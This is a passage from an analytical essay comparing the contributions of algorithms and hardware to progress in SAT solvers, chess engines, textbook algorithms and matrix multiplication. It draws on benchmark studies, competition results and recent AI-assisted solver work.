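| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 100 | 184 |
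| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 72 | 187 |

Grasp probably rose only from 73 to 76 because of the bug, not because an old algorithm gained nothing from twenty years of hardware improvements. A program that misreads a formula can give a quick answer on any machine. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called the 2020 experiment "bogus" because of such errors. On one unsatisfiable formula, zChaff reported a solution within 0.1 seconds, and Grasp made the same mistake. They expected fixing the errors to make the new solvers look much better, but the new solvers' lead shrank in the corrected version because the replacements for the faulty solvers, especially Forklift, were stronger.

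Both versions conclude that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware, based on a comparison of new solvers on the old machine with old solvers on the new machine. In 2020 the new solvers averaged 94 solved instances and the old solvers 80, but after the corrections the averages were 92 and 91. The old solvers on the new machine did better as a group, with 134 instances that at least one of them could solve, compared with 124 for the new solvers on the old machine. A draw would be a fairer conclusion. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, which shares three authors with the experiment, nevertheless cites it to support the claim that algorithmic progress "dominates".

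If changing the solver and changing the machine have about the same effect on the number of problems solved, the typical speedups from the two are probably similar, whatever their size. Algorithms would then account for about 50 per cent of the total speedup on a log scale, in line with the 42 to 61 per cent for linear and mixed-integer solvers.

### What the headline leaves out

The comparison uses only two of the four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new machines. All four together suggest that better algorithms and better hardware reinforce each other, and the corrections did not change that. The old solvers solved about 49 more instances on the new machine than on the old one, and the new solvers solved 94 more.

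The number of extra instances solved does not measure speedup, though. Suppose a solver needs 1,000 seconds for each of 100 instances and 100,000 seconds for each of another 100. With a limit of 900 seconds per instance, it solves none. Making it ten times faster adds 100 instances, the next tenfold speedup adds none, and the one after that adds another 100. The 200 instances in the actual experiment were selected by a method that favours medium difficulty, so some of the extra gain from changing both could reflect how many instances had needed only slightly more than the time limit.

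Better evidence that the two reinforce each other comes from a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to illustrate successive methods. Knuth's plain DPLL solver solved 6 instances on the old machine and 6 on the new one, while the CDCL solver went from 30 to 98. (Knuth's DPLL solver with preprocessing is another warning about unchecked answers: it went from 4 to 45 in the 2020 version, but solved 12 on both machines in the corrected one.)

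One would expect this from a search whose running time grows exponentially. If every extra variable doubles the running time, a machine twenty times faster can handle only about four more variables. If a better algorithm reduces the growth to 10 per cent per variable, the same speedup adds about 31.

Some new solvers also depend on new hardware. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved one fewer instance than Glucose on the new machine but 33 fewer on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because its data structures are designed for processors with large caches, the fast memory on the chip.

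The choice of instances also affected the result, because they had to suit both eras. Glucose solved nearly all of a collection from the early 1990s in under a second each, while some recent competition formulas were too large for the old machine. Fichte and colleagues chose instances from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Leaving out the largest modern formulas probably understates what new algorithms can do. But the experiment also limited the new hardware, since it tested only single-core solvers and let them use a small fraction of the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory.

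### Yearly gains in competitions

SAT researchers have held regular competitions since 2002, which give a more continuous record. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimates that solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. The detailed results for 2007 to 2011 are somewhat higher. On 189 industrial and handcrafted instances, the best solving time fell by an average of 19 per cent a year. For random formulas, it fell by 12 or 29 per cent a year, depending on whether Grace used the easier or the harder end of each problem type. Some of this improvement may come from hardware, because the organisers switched to newer processors with larger caches in 2011.

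These rates compound. Over twenty years, cutting solving time by 5 per cent a year gives a speedup of about 3, while 15 per cent gives 26 and 19 per cent gives 68. The Time Leap Challenge did not report a speedup, but Koch and colleagues' hardware speedup of 20, for a similar pair of chips, gives a rough idea. If algorithms gave the same speedup between 2003 and 2019, they cut solving times by about 17 per cent a year, so the two studies may largely agree.

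Grace's method also leaves out the most dramatic gains, where a problem goes from unsolvable to easy, because it covers only instances that some solver finished in both of two consecutive competitions. It gives easy problems the same weight as hard ones, although solvers improved by 9 per cent a year on problems that first took under a second and by 24 per cent a year on those that first took over 100 seconds.

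Examples chosen in hindsight have the opposite bias. Grace cites a collection by João Marques-Silva, one of Grasp's creators, in which the time to solve one instance fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Marques-Silva picked the instances to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware the solvers ran on. Even in that collection, one instance remained unsolved.

For a longer view, Biere and colleagues repaired the code of past competition winners and ran them all on the same type of machine from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Their slides, *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), give the number of instances each one solved:

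| Solver | 2011 competition set (300 instances) | 2022 competition set (400 instances) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 |

Kissat-MAB solved 2.4 times as many instances as Chaff on the 2011 set and 6 times as many on the 2022 set. Both comparisons used the same solvers and machine, so the difference is entirely due to the choice of problems.

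Biere and colleagues wanted to refute a claim, made by Marques-Silva among others, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. They found slow progress in most years and a jump every three to five years, for example when solvers began to simplify formulas before the search around 2005. The table partly supports both views. Solvers kept improving after 2008, but progress on the 2022 set slowed, from 143 more instances solved in the seven years between Chaff and MiniSat to 94 more in the next thirteen.

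Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they have a stake in the answer as competitors or organisers, and that developers tune new solvers on past competition problems. They also mention a study by other researchers that compared the winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on optimisation problems, which require many related SAT searches. The winners were no better than MiniSat except on two families of problems.

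Many recent winners build on one another's code. Kissat won all three main-track categories in 2024, and the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* notes that the runners-up descended from earlier versions of Kissat. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modified Kissat won that year with 327 of 400 instances solved, while second and third place solved 321 and 317.

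The winner solved 276 instances in 2026, but both the problems and the machines had changed, so the lower count doesn't show that solvers got worse. The problems change every year because the SAT Competition requires each main-track team to submit 20 new instances.

The 2026 results do show how little extra hardware can add. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by the research group behind the winning parallel solver, gives these figures:

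| Track | Cores | Time limit per instance | Instances solved by the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The cloud solver could use up to 32 times as much processor time per instance as the main-track winner, and it solved 9 per cent more instances. The extra cores mainly produced answers sooner, since the cloud solver was allowed one twenty-fifth of the wall-clock time.

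### Solvers rewritten by AI agents

Language models have begun to do some of this algorithmic work. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) describes an early example, in which a model repeatedly modified solver code and tested the result. This improved Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, by 11 per cent on the competition's standard score, which is the average running time with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. Z3 is easier to improve than a recent competition winner.

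Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, tried to beat the competition's winning solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and revised them over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes, another edited the code, and the system tested the new solver on the 400 instances from 2024. Automatic checks removed versions that crashed, gave invalid answers or became much slower. The solvers improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles, partly because the system combined the strengths of the original five, and more slowly after that.

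Yu and colleagues then tested the AI-written solvers on the 2025 competition instances, which the system had never used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 instances, while the top two human-designed entries solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the human teams could also study the 2024 solvers and problems.

A lead of 13 instances is about 4 per cent. When Biere and colleagues tested the winners from 2020, 2021 and 2022 on the 2022 set, they solved 276, 284 and 281 instances, so 13 is more than a typical year's progress, although the problems differ. Hardware can also affect a lead this small. The human winner solved 327 instances in the official 2025 competition and 334 on Yu and colleagues' machines, a gain of 7 with the same code.

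People still supplied much of the structure, including the checks and an initial set of rules for the agents. Agents that started without those rules consistently did worse. The search also needed a lot of computation. If each cycle tested one solver with the competition's limit of 5,000 seconds, the tests could have taken up to about 39,000 processor-hours, in addition to the computation needed to run the language models.

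In *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026), language models started from published papers instead of existing winning solvers. They used the papers to plan and write CoreForge, a solver for MaxSAT, the related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, and then revised it over repeated rounds of testing and auditing.

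## Chess engines

A chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, always finds some move, so counting solved problems doesn't work here. Researchers measure how well it plays, usually with the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for human players. Ratings predict results. With a rating D points above the opponent's, a player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points gives 76 per cent and 400 points gives 91 per cent.

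An average club player is rated about 1500 and players at national level are rated above 2000, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, then the highest rating any human had achieved. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a rating of 3547 for Stockfish 13, a 2021 version of the leading free engine.

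Chess engines get their ratings almost entirely from games against other engines, so those ratings are only loosely comparable with human ones. The Stockfish developers warn that the rating gap between two engines also depends on the other opponents in the pool, the thinking time and the starting positions. Draws narrow the gap, so an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 is rated only about 60 points above an opponent it has clearly outplayed.

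### Search, evaluation and diminishing returns

A chess engine combines search with evaluation. The search works through the engine's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the engine's replies to those, and so on. The evaluation scores how good the position at the end of each line is. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. If each side always had ten moves, looking four half-moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead a million.

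Alpha-beta search reduces the number of positions a chess engine must examine. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level, then considers another move and sees that the first reply it examines would win the engine's queen. It can reject that second move without checking the other replies. Modern engines also skip moves that merely look bad, at the risk of missing a good one. In deep searches, Stockfish 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 moves per position, out of the 20 to 40 usually available.

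Each extra half-move of search depth multiplies the computation required. In early experiments with Belle, a chess machine, an extra half-move added about 200 rating points on average. Steady growth in rating therefore requires exponential growth in compute. Across programs from 1957 to 2019, Thompson and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in compute is associated with 242 more points, or about 73 per doubling.

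For a single engine, the gain per doubling also shrinks as play improves. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, and had the faster and slower versions play each other. In this selection from the results, each row has a sixteenth of the compute of the row above:

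| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

A strong engine makes few mistakes that a deeper search would correct, and more of its games end in draws. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, shows that later versions gain less from extra time. In games with about five seconds a side, 20 per cent more time added 38 points to Stockfish 7's rating but only 25 to Stockfish 15's.

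The table is also a reason to doubt another result from Thompson and colleagues, that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess performance. Algorithms improved over the same decades as hardware, so a regression on compute also captures much of their effect. Its slope predicts that a sixteenfold cut in compute loses about 290 points from any starting level. Stockfish 8 lost a third of the predicted amount at the top of the range and three times the predicted amount at the bottom.

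### Kasparov's level on a desktop computer

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips and could examine 200 million positions a second. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimated how well an ordinary computer of the time could have played with later software. Using modern machines, hippke ran 10,000 games of Stockfish 8 against slowed-down versions of itself and against older engines, and used old benchmarks to match each speed to a historical processor. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level, about 2850 points, on a 100 MHz 486 from 1994.

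hippke calls this situation a hardware overhang: enough compute is available, but the algorithms are too poor to use it well. During an overhang, a better algorithm can raise performance at once on machines that people already own. For chess, hippke put the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or roughly ten years of hardware progress.

The 2021 repeat used Stockfish speeds measured on old processors instead of general speed ratings. This moved the estimated year in which Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov to 1997. Actual PC programs reached that level around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years.

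Neither date is precise. Interpolating between the 2021 results gives about 83,000 positions a move for Stockfish 8 to reach 2850. A 386 processor from 1989, which hippke lists at 1,000 positions a second, would take 83 seconds to search that many, well under the roughly three minutes a move allowed in tournament games. This would make the overhang longer. But the rating comes from games between engines, and a real PC from 1989 would have had very little memory. The evidence for an overhang of many years seems strong, but not strong enough to establish its exact length.

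### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

The reverse test runs an old engine on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6.0, from a series of programs among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a then-current Stockfish. Like a solver run that hits its time limit, this result shows that the gap is very large but not how large. Even one draw in 1,000 games would correspond to a gap of about 1,320 Elo points.

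hippke then chose engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good desktop processor costing under $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million positions a second, or about 8 times.

Giving Stockfish 3 the eightfold increase in compute closed 189 points of its gap to Stockfish 13. The whole gap was 379 points on CCRL, a public list that rates many engines, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's matches between its own versions. The extra compute therefore closed 50 per cent of the gap by the first measure and 30 per cent by the second, and hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 per cent of progress in chess and algorithms explain the rest.

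That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 379 points don't include any hardware progress. According to Ferdy, in *CCRL Blitz conditions*, the list's testers use a Stockfish 10 benchmark to adjust the thinking time on each machine, so that every engine gets the equivalent of an Intel i7-4770K, the processor hippke used to represent 2013. Adding the gain from hardware to the 379 points gives 568, of which hardware contributed 33 per cent. With the 631 points, which also come from direct matches between versions, the total is 820 and hardware's share is 23 per cent.

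Even the corrected shares mix ratings measured under different conditions. Stockfish 3 gained about 63 points from each of the first three doublings of compute. Closing a gap of 379 points with 32 times the compute, or five doublings, would require 95 points from each of the last two, and closing a gap of 631 would require 221 from each. Returns normally fall as compute increases, so neither gap seems consistent with the games hippke played.

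Comparing the two compute factors, 32 for software and 8 for hardware, is safer than using ratings. On a log scale, algorithms then account for 63 per cent of the progress and hardware for 37 per cent. The hardware share falls within hippke's range, although the reasoning behind that range was wrong.

The two rating gaps differ for several reasons. hippke attributes the higher one to self-play, which exaggerates differences. This is probably because versions of one engine share most of their code, so the newer one finds nearly everything the older one finds and a little more. CCRL may instead understate differences. A participant in the forum thread *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021) explains that CCRL's rating formula shrinks gaps when many games are drawn, and suggests that this could halve the recent measured gains of top engines. The choice of openings also matters. In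 one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points with one set of starting positions and by 72 with another.

All of hippke's games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less. hippke assumed that the results would hold for longer games, but the Stockfish project's later tests make this doubtful. When Stockfish 17 had ten seconds a game, plus a small increment per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time to match it. When Stockfish 17 had a minute, the factor rose to about 16, which is an extrapolation because Stockfish 14 still lost by 46 points in the longest test, where it had eight times as long. If Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 behave the same way, the factor of 32 is too low for serious games.

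### Adapting to bigger computers

A software gain that grows with compute is hard to extrapolate. Some of the measured progress in chess engines may come from programmers adapting them to faster machines, and that part would slow if the machines stopped improving. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), which offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments. He wanted to know how far a large increase in research effort could improve software.

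Christiano proposed two matches:

1. Run the old engine on its original hardware, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

Suppose the new engine needs 1 per cent of the old hardware in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. Software has then improved by a factor of 100 at the task the old programmers designed their engine for. The remaining factor of 100 in the second match comes from adaptation to larger computers.

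hippke later made the first comparison with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish 8 could have won that event with about 50 times less compute, while hardware over the same period had improved by far more than 1,000 times. At the 1995 level of play, then, algorithms account for at most 36 per cent of the progress. The second comparison has no such number, because Fritz can't reach modern strength with any practical amount of compute.

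Adaptation accounts for much of the progress Christiano asked about, though nobody has measured exactly how much. A team in 1995 with access to the next twenty years of chess software would have cut its computing needs about 50-fold. That is a large saving, but much smaller than the one implied by calculating how much computing power Fritz would need to match a modern engine.

Larger memory explains only a little of the adaptation, at least in recent engines. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already analysed. When its developers cut the table from 64 megabytes to 1 megabyte, Stockfish 15.1 lost 48 points in one-minute games.

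Elo ratings can hide the effect of scale, because the gap in points between engines shrinks as games get longer. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish 15 is 429 points above Stockfish 8 in games of about eight seconds a side, 326 at one minute and 290 at just over two minutes. Yet the Stockfish project's tests suggest that the older engine needs a larger multiple of compute to catch up in longer games. Both can be true, because longer games produce more draws and each doubling of thinking time adds fewer points. An analyst who measures progress in points would therefore conclude that better software matters less on fast machines, which is the opposite of what the compute measure suggests.

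### Neural evaluation

The largest recent change in chess software was in how engines evaluate positions. For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, as a formula that scored features such as the pieces on the board. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, instead used a large neural network trained by playing against itself. It examined far fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluated them more accurately. In late 2017 it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses (*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, 2026).

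Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same kind, needs a GPU to play at full strength. hippke found that it did comparatively badly on slow processors. It could reach about 3000 points on a Pentium 200 from the 1990s, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half the compute to reach that level.

Stockfish replaced its handwritten formula with NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor, but kept its alpha-beta search. According to *PAWN* (2026), developers introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Since a move changes only a few squares, the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers switched off these updates, Stockfish ran 46 per cent slower and lost 68 points.

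Even with this shortcut, the network is slower than the old formula. In separate tests on the same model of processor, the last handwritten version searched 2.3 million positions a second and a network version from 2023 searched 1.3 million. More accurate evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. In the Stockfish project's five-second games, version 12, the first official release with NNUE, gained 174 points over version 11. That is over a third of the 477 points gained between version 7 in 2016 and version 13 in 2021. The factor of 32 that hippke measured includes this gain.

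NNUE counts as algorithmic progress, but it would have been little use on much older machines. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that it needs more memory than a 1997 computer had. It also runs best on processors that can apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

Stockfish's training needed far more computation than a game does. The Chessprogramming wiki records that Stockfish 14 used a GPU-accelerated training program and billions of positions from the Leela project. By version 16, the Stockfish project could test new ideas on tens of thousands of processor cores. A match that counts only thinking time omits the computation used for training and testing. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that would have taken too much computation to produce in the old engine's time, or at least to measure its effect, because including it would exaggerate the returns to human research.

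Knowing the method doesn't remove the need for training compute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an attempt to train a self-play engine on a limited budget. The engine's progress levelled off roughly 400 points below the upper end of the range for Stockfish 13. Two of the paper's four suggested remedies, a substantially larger network and more search during training games, would require more compute.

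### How the split has changed

An older comparison attributes most of the improvement to hardware. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, reports a test by Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. On the same machine, the 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hyatt estimated that hardware had become 1,000 times faster and that each doubling was worth about 80 points, for a hardware gain of 800 points. He thought both gains were too high but trusted their ratio. At 80 points per doubling, the software gain is equivalent to running on hardware about 23 times faster.

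A later estimate is nearly the reverse, attributing a speedup factor of about 400 to software and 10 to hardware. It comes from a Stockfish maintainer quoted in *Software vs hardware* (Uski, 2022), who said that someone using Stockfish 2 on a top processor from 2010 would need over 4,000 times as long to match the analysis of a 2022 user.

| Comparison | Period | Algorithms | Hardware | Algorithms' log share |
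| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafty, Hyatt | 1995–2010 | 23× | 1,000× | 31% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, hippke | 2013–2021 | 32× | 8× | 63% |
| Stockfish 2 and 14.1, maintainer's estimate | 2010–2022 | 400× | 10× | 72% |

Slower hardware progress explains part of the shift. Hyatt's figures imply that hardware speed doubled every 18 months, while the other two imply that it doubled about every three years. Software progress also sped up, from a doubling about every three years to one every year and a half or less. The estimates cover different engines and use different methods, and the maintainer's figures are rough, so the trend is more reliable than the individual percentages.

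*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates that Stockfish's software efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, with a visible jump when NNUE arrived in 2020. It converts rating gains into compute by treating every 99 points as a doubling of compute. This conversion would turn the 631-point gap from self-play into a factor of 83, but hippke measured a factor of 32 directly, so the 55 per cent estimate could be too high.

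Progress has continued since then. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 points over version 18. These gains look small partly because most games between top engines are draws. Against version 18, version 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

A match with unequal thinking times better shows the cumulative gain. In the forum thread *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), Stockfish 18 played 100 games against Houdini 6.03, a strong engine from 2017 with a handwritten evaluation. Both ran on one core of the same processor, but Houdini had 15 minutes a game and Stockfish had 9 seconds, with increments in the same proportion. Stockfish won by 65.5 to 34.5. This was one enthusiast's experiment, but the margin is too wide to be luck. It implies that in about eight years,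 better software alone cut the computing time needed for the same strength of play by a factor of more than 100, at least for games this fast.

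## Fields where algorithms improved little, and what broad surveys found

Solvers and chess engines are popular examples of algorithmic progress because they improved a great deal and people kept good records, so they are a doubtful guide to other fields. Two surveys covered a wider range. Grace, whose figures for SAT competitions appear above, gathered the data available in 2013 on six areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, chose problems from textbooks, whether or not anyone had found better algorithms for them.

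### Six domains

Grace studied SAT solving, games (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, operations research (which includes mixed-integer solvers) and machine learning, and concluded that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains. Counted in doublings, the log share of algorithms is therefore 33 to 50 per cent, somewhat lower than in the solver studies.

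In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap between two players. By this measure, programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Part of the evidence comes from a contest, held until 2000, in which the best program played strong young humans. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall in three other years. Later data come from an online server, where the program Zen19 gained close to one rank a year between 2009 and 2013.

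The hardware varied in both records. Grace estimated its contribution from tests in which Go programs played with more or less computation per move. Each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, which is consistent with hardware supplying about half of the progress. Nobody had run old and new programs on the same machine, so the split is a rough inference.

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. The largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, an increase of roughly 5.5 digits a year. But the computation used for each record also grew, with processor time, adjusted for processor speed, rising about 10,000-fold after 1990. That figure is approximate because the unit for processor time changed in 2000 and Grace had to choose a plausible conversion. Grace does not determine how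 much of the progress in factoring came from algorithms.

For physics simulation, Grace relied on a 2004 report that argued for more support for large-scale simulation. One of its charts shows software and hardware contributing about equally to simulations of magnetic fusion. The report also describes simulations of spin systems, which are simplified models of magnets. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped these up about 1,000-fold and better methods added another factor of ten million, so algorithms account for 70 per cent of the combined gain on a log scale. Grace suspected that the report had chosen its examples to show progress, and noted that the chart came with little explanation.

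### How much the 50–100 per cent range can bear

The range doesn't cover all of Grace's results. Mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year, while SAT solvers needed 5 to 15 per cent less time each year. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the algorithmic gain is 200 per cent of the hardware gain for mixed-integer solvers and between 15 and 47 per cent for SAT solvers. For factoring and machine learning, Grace doesn't separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains. The range is therefore a judgement about the middle of widely spread results, based mostly on chess, Go and physics. The mixed-integer data come from Bixby's tests of CPLEX and Gurobi, so they don't independently confirm the solver figures given earlier.

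Some of the records are very sparse. A staff-scheduling collection covered 48 problems and 16 algorithms over nine years, but had no result for most combinations of the two. Where the chart shows no progress, there were usually only two results, and the later one was worse. A Swedish chess rating list has a different problem. It moved to faster computers in 2008, at about the time a much stronger program joined it, so the jump in its ratings combines the effects of better hardware and better software.

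Grace called the report "a collection of first glances". AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the 50 to 100 per cent range "with low confidence" and warns that the underlying data end in 2013. This cutoff matters most for machine learning, where Grace found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy. Grace's report quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that language and vision software tended to level off well below human ability. It also quotes Yann LeCun on a neural network that had just achieved a 15 per cent error rate in an image-recognition contest where everyone else had 25 per cent. AI Impacts notes that by 2017 observers generally agreed that progress in machine learning had sped up, which a forecast extending the 2013 trend would have missed.

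To limit selection bias, Grace advises readers to trust competitions more than retrospective studies, and problems that people chose early more than those they chose after seeing progress. Grace also warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones that matter as much. For example, how well a program recognises speech in one setting is easier to measure than how many settings it works in.

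In an online discussion of Grace's report, one participant thought the six areas were included largely because their data were the easiest to get. Others then suggested more success stories. One was a gain of 20 orders of magnitude in three years in verifiable computation, which lets one computer check another's work. Another was a 2012 browser that ran JavaScript 134 times faster than a 2002 one on the same hardware. Someone also proposed data compression, but another participant thought dramatic progress was unlikely there because information theory limits how small a file can become. A collection of the cases that come to mind would contain mostly fields with large gains.

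### A census of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this bias. They identified 11 areas of computer science from the courses of 20 leading universities. For each area, they chose one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed. From these 57 textbooks they drew 113 "algorithm families", each containing the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements.

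An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it reduced the growth of the number of steps in the worst case, for example from n² to n log n, where n is the size of the input. To measure the gain, they divided the old number of steps by the new number at a given n. If the gain took t years, the yearly rate is

(old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1.

They compared these rates with the growth of processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

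| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The results depend on the problem size, n, for the same reason as in the sorting example at the start. If that improvement from n² steps to n log₂ n had taken forty years, the yearly rate would have been 12 per cent at a thousand items and 31 per cent at a million. The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only when n reaches about a trillion.

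Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even at large sizes. Some of these problems may have attracted little research, and some remain intractable. Others already had an optimal algorithm. Comparison sorting, for instance, needs about n log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, achieves this.

At the other extreme, 14 per cent of families improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. In most of these, the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one took polynomial time, such as n³, a gain that faster computers could not match on large problems. One example is arranging data in a search tree to make the average lookup as fast as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n² steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced this to n log n.

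Such discoveries are rarer than yearly rates suggest. The average algorithm family had 1.44 improvements in its entire history, so a rate of 15 per cent a year usually describes one or two jumps with decades of no change around them. Researchers improved 34 per cent of known families in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades.

These findings weaken the claim of the US President's advisers that algorithms had vastly outpaced processors "in many areas". Sherry and Thompson point out that the advisers' only evidence came from linear solvers. For problems of a million items, algorithms improved no faster than hardware in 70 per cent of the textbook families.

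But the survey would also miss most of the progress described in the last three sections. It covers only exact methods, which excludes chess engines, and it compares them by their worst case. When an algorithm family moves from one exponential algorithm to another, Sherry and Thompson count the effective improvement as zero. Modern SAT and mixed-integer solvers still take exponential time in the worst case, so their decades of progress would also count as zero. "Little or no improvement" means that the worst-case guarantee hardly improved, but software can become much faster on practical problems without a better guarantee.

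Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are large. Their survey doesn't test this, because it covers only problems with an exact answer that an algorithm is guaranteed to find, which excludes training a neural network.

### When a better exponent helps

The calculation also leaves out constant factors. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000n, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

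| Problem size (n) | Old method, n² | New method, 1,000n | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 seconds | 1 second | 1,000 |

The exponent of n in the running time has fallen from 2 to 1, but at n = 1,000 the new method is no faster because its constant factor cancels the gain. At n = 1,000,000, the new method saves more than 16 minutes. Ignoring the constant would give calculated speedups of 1,000 at the smaller n and 1,000,000 at the larger.

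Sherry and Thompson checked whether this was a common problem. For 65 per cent of the families, they could count the steps of the first and last algorithms with the constants included, and including them barely changed the improvements. They caution that the remaining families may be different, since the steps of complicated algorithms, such as those for matrix multiplication, are harder to count and the constants may be larger.

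### Matrix multiplication

The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The four entries can be blocks of a larger matrix, so a program can use the same method again to multiply the blocks. Each time n doubles, the number of multiplications then grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so the total is about n^2.81 instead of n³.

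The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices must grow with n. Decades of work lowered the best known upper bound on it to about 2.371. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall called the gains since 1987 small and "extremely difficult to obtain".

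OpenAI's AI-generated proofs settled the exponent of matrix multiplication in the autumn of 2026, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. A 111-page paper on 24 November proved that it cannot be lower, and came with a version of the result in the proof-checking language Lean. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, the lowest value possible for a result with n² entries.

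The faster method is not usable at practical sizes. The October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then gave an explicit algorithm, but calls it "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. Like Strassen's method, it relies on a fixed recipe for multiplying blocks. The recipe has a size parameter c, and the exponent can come arbitrarily close to

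(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

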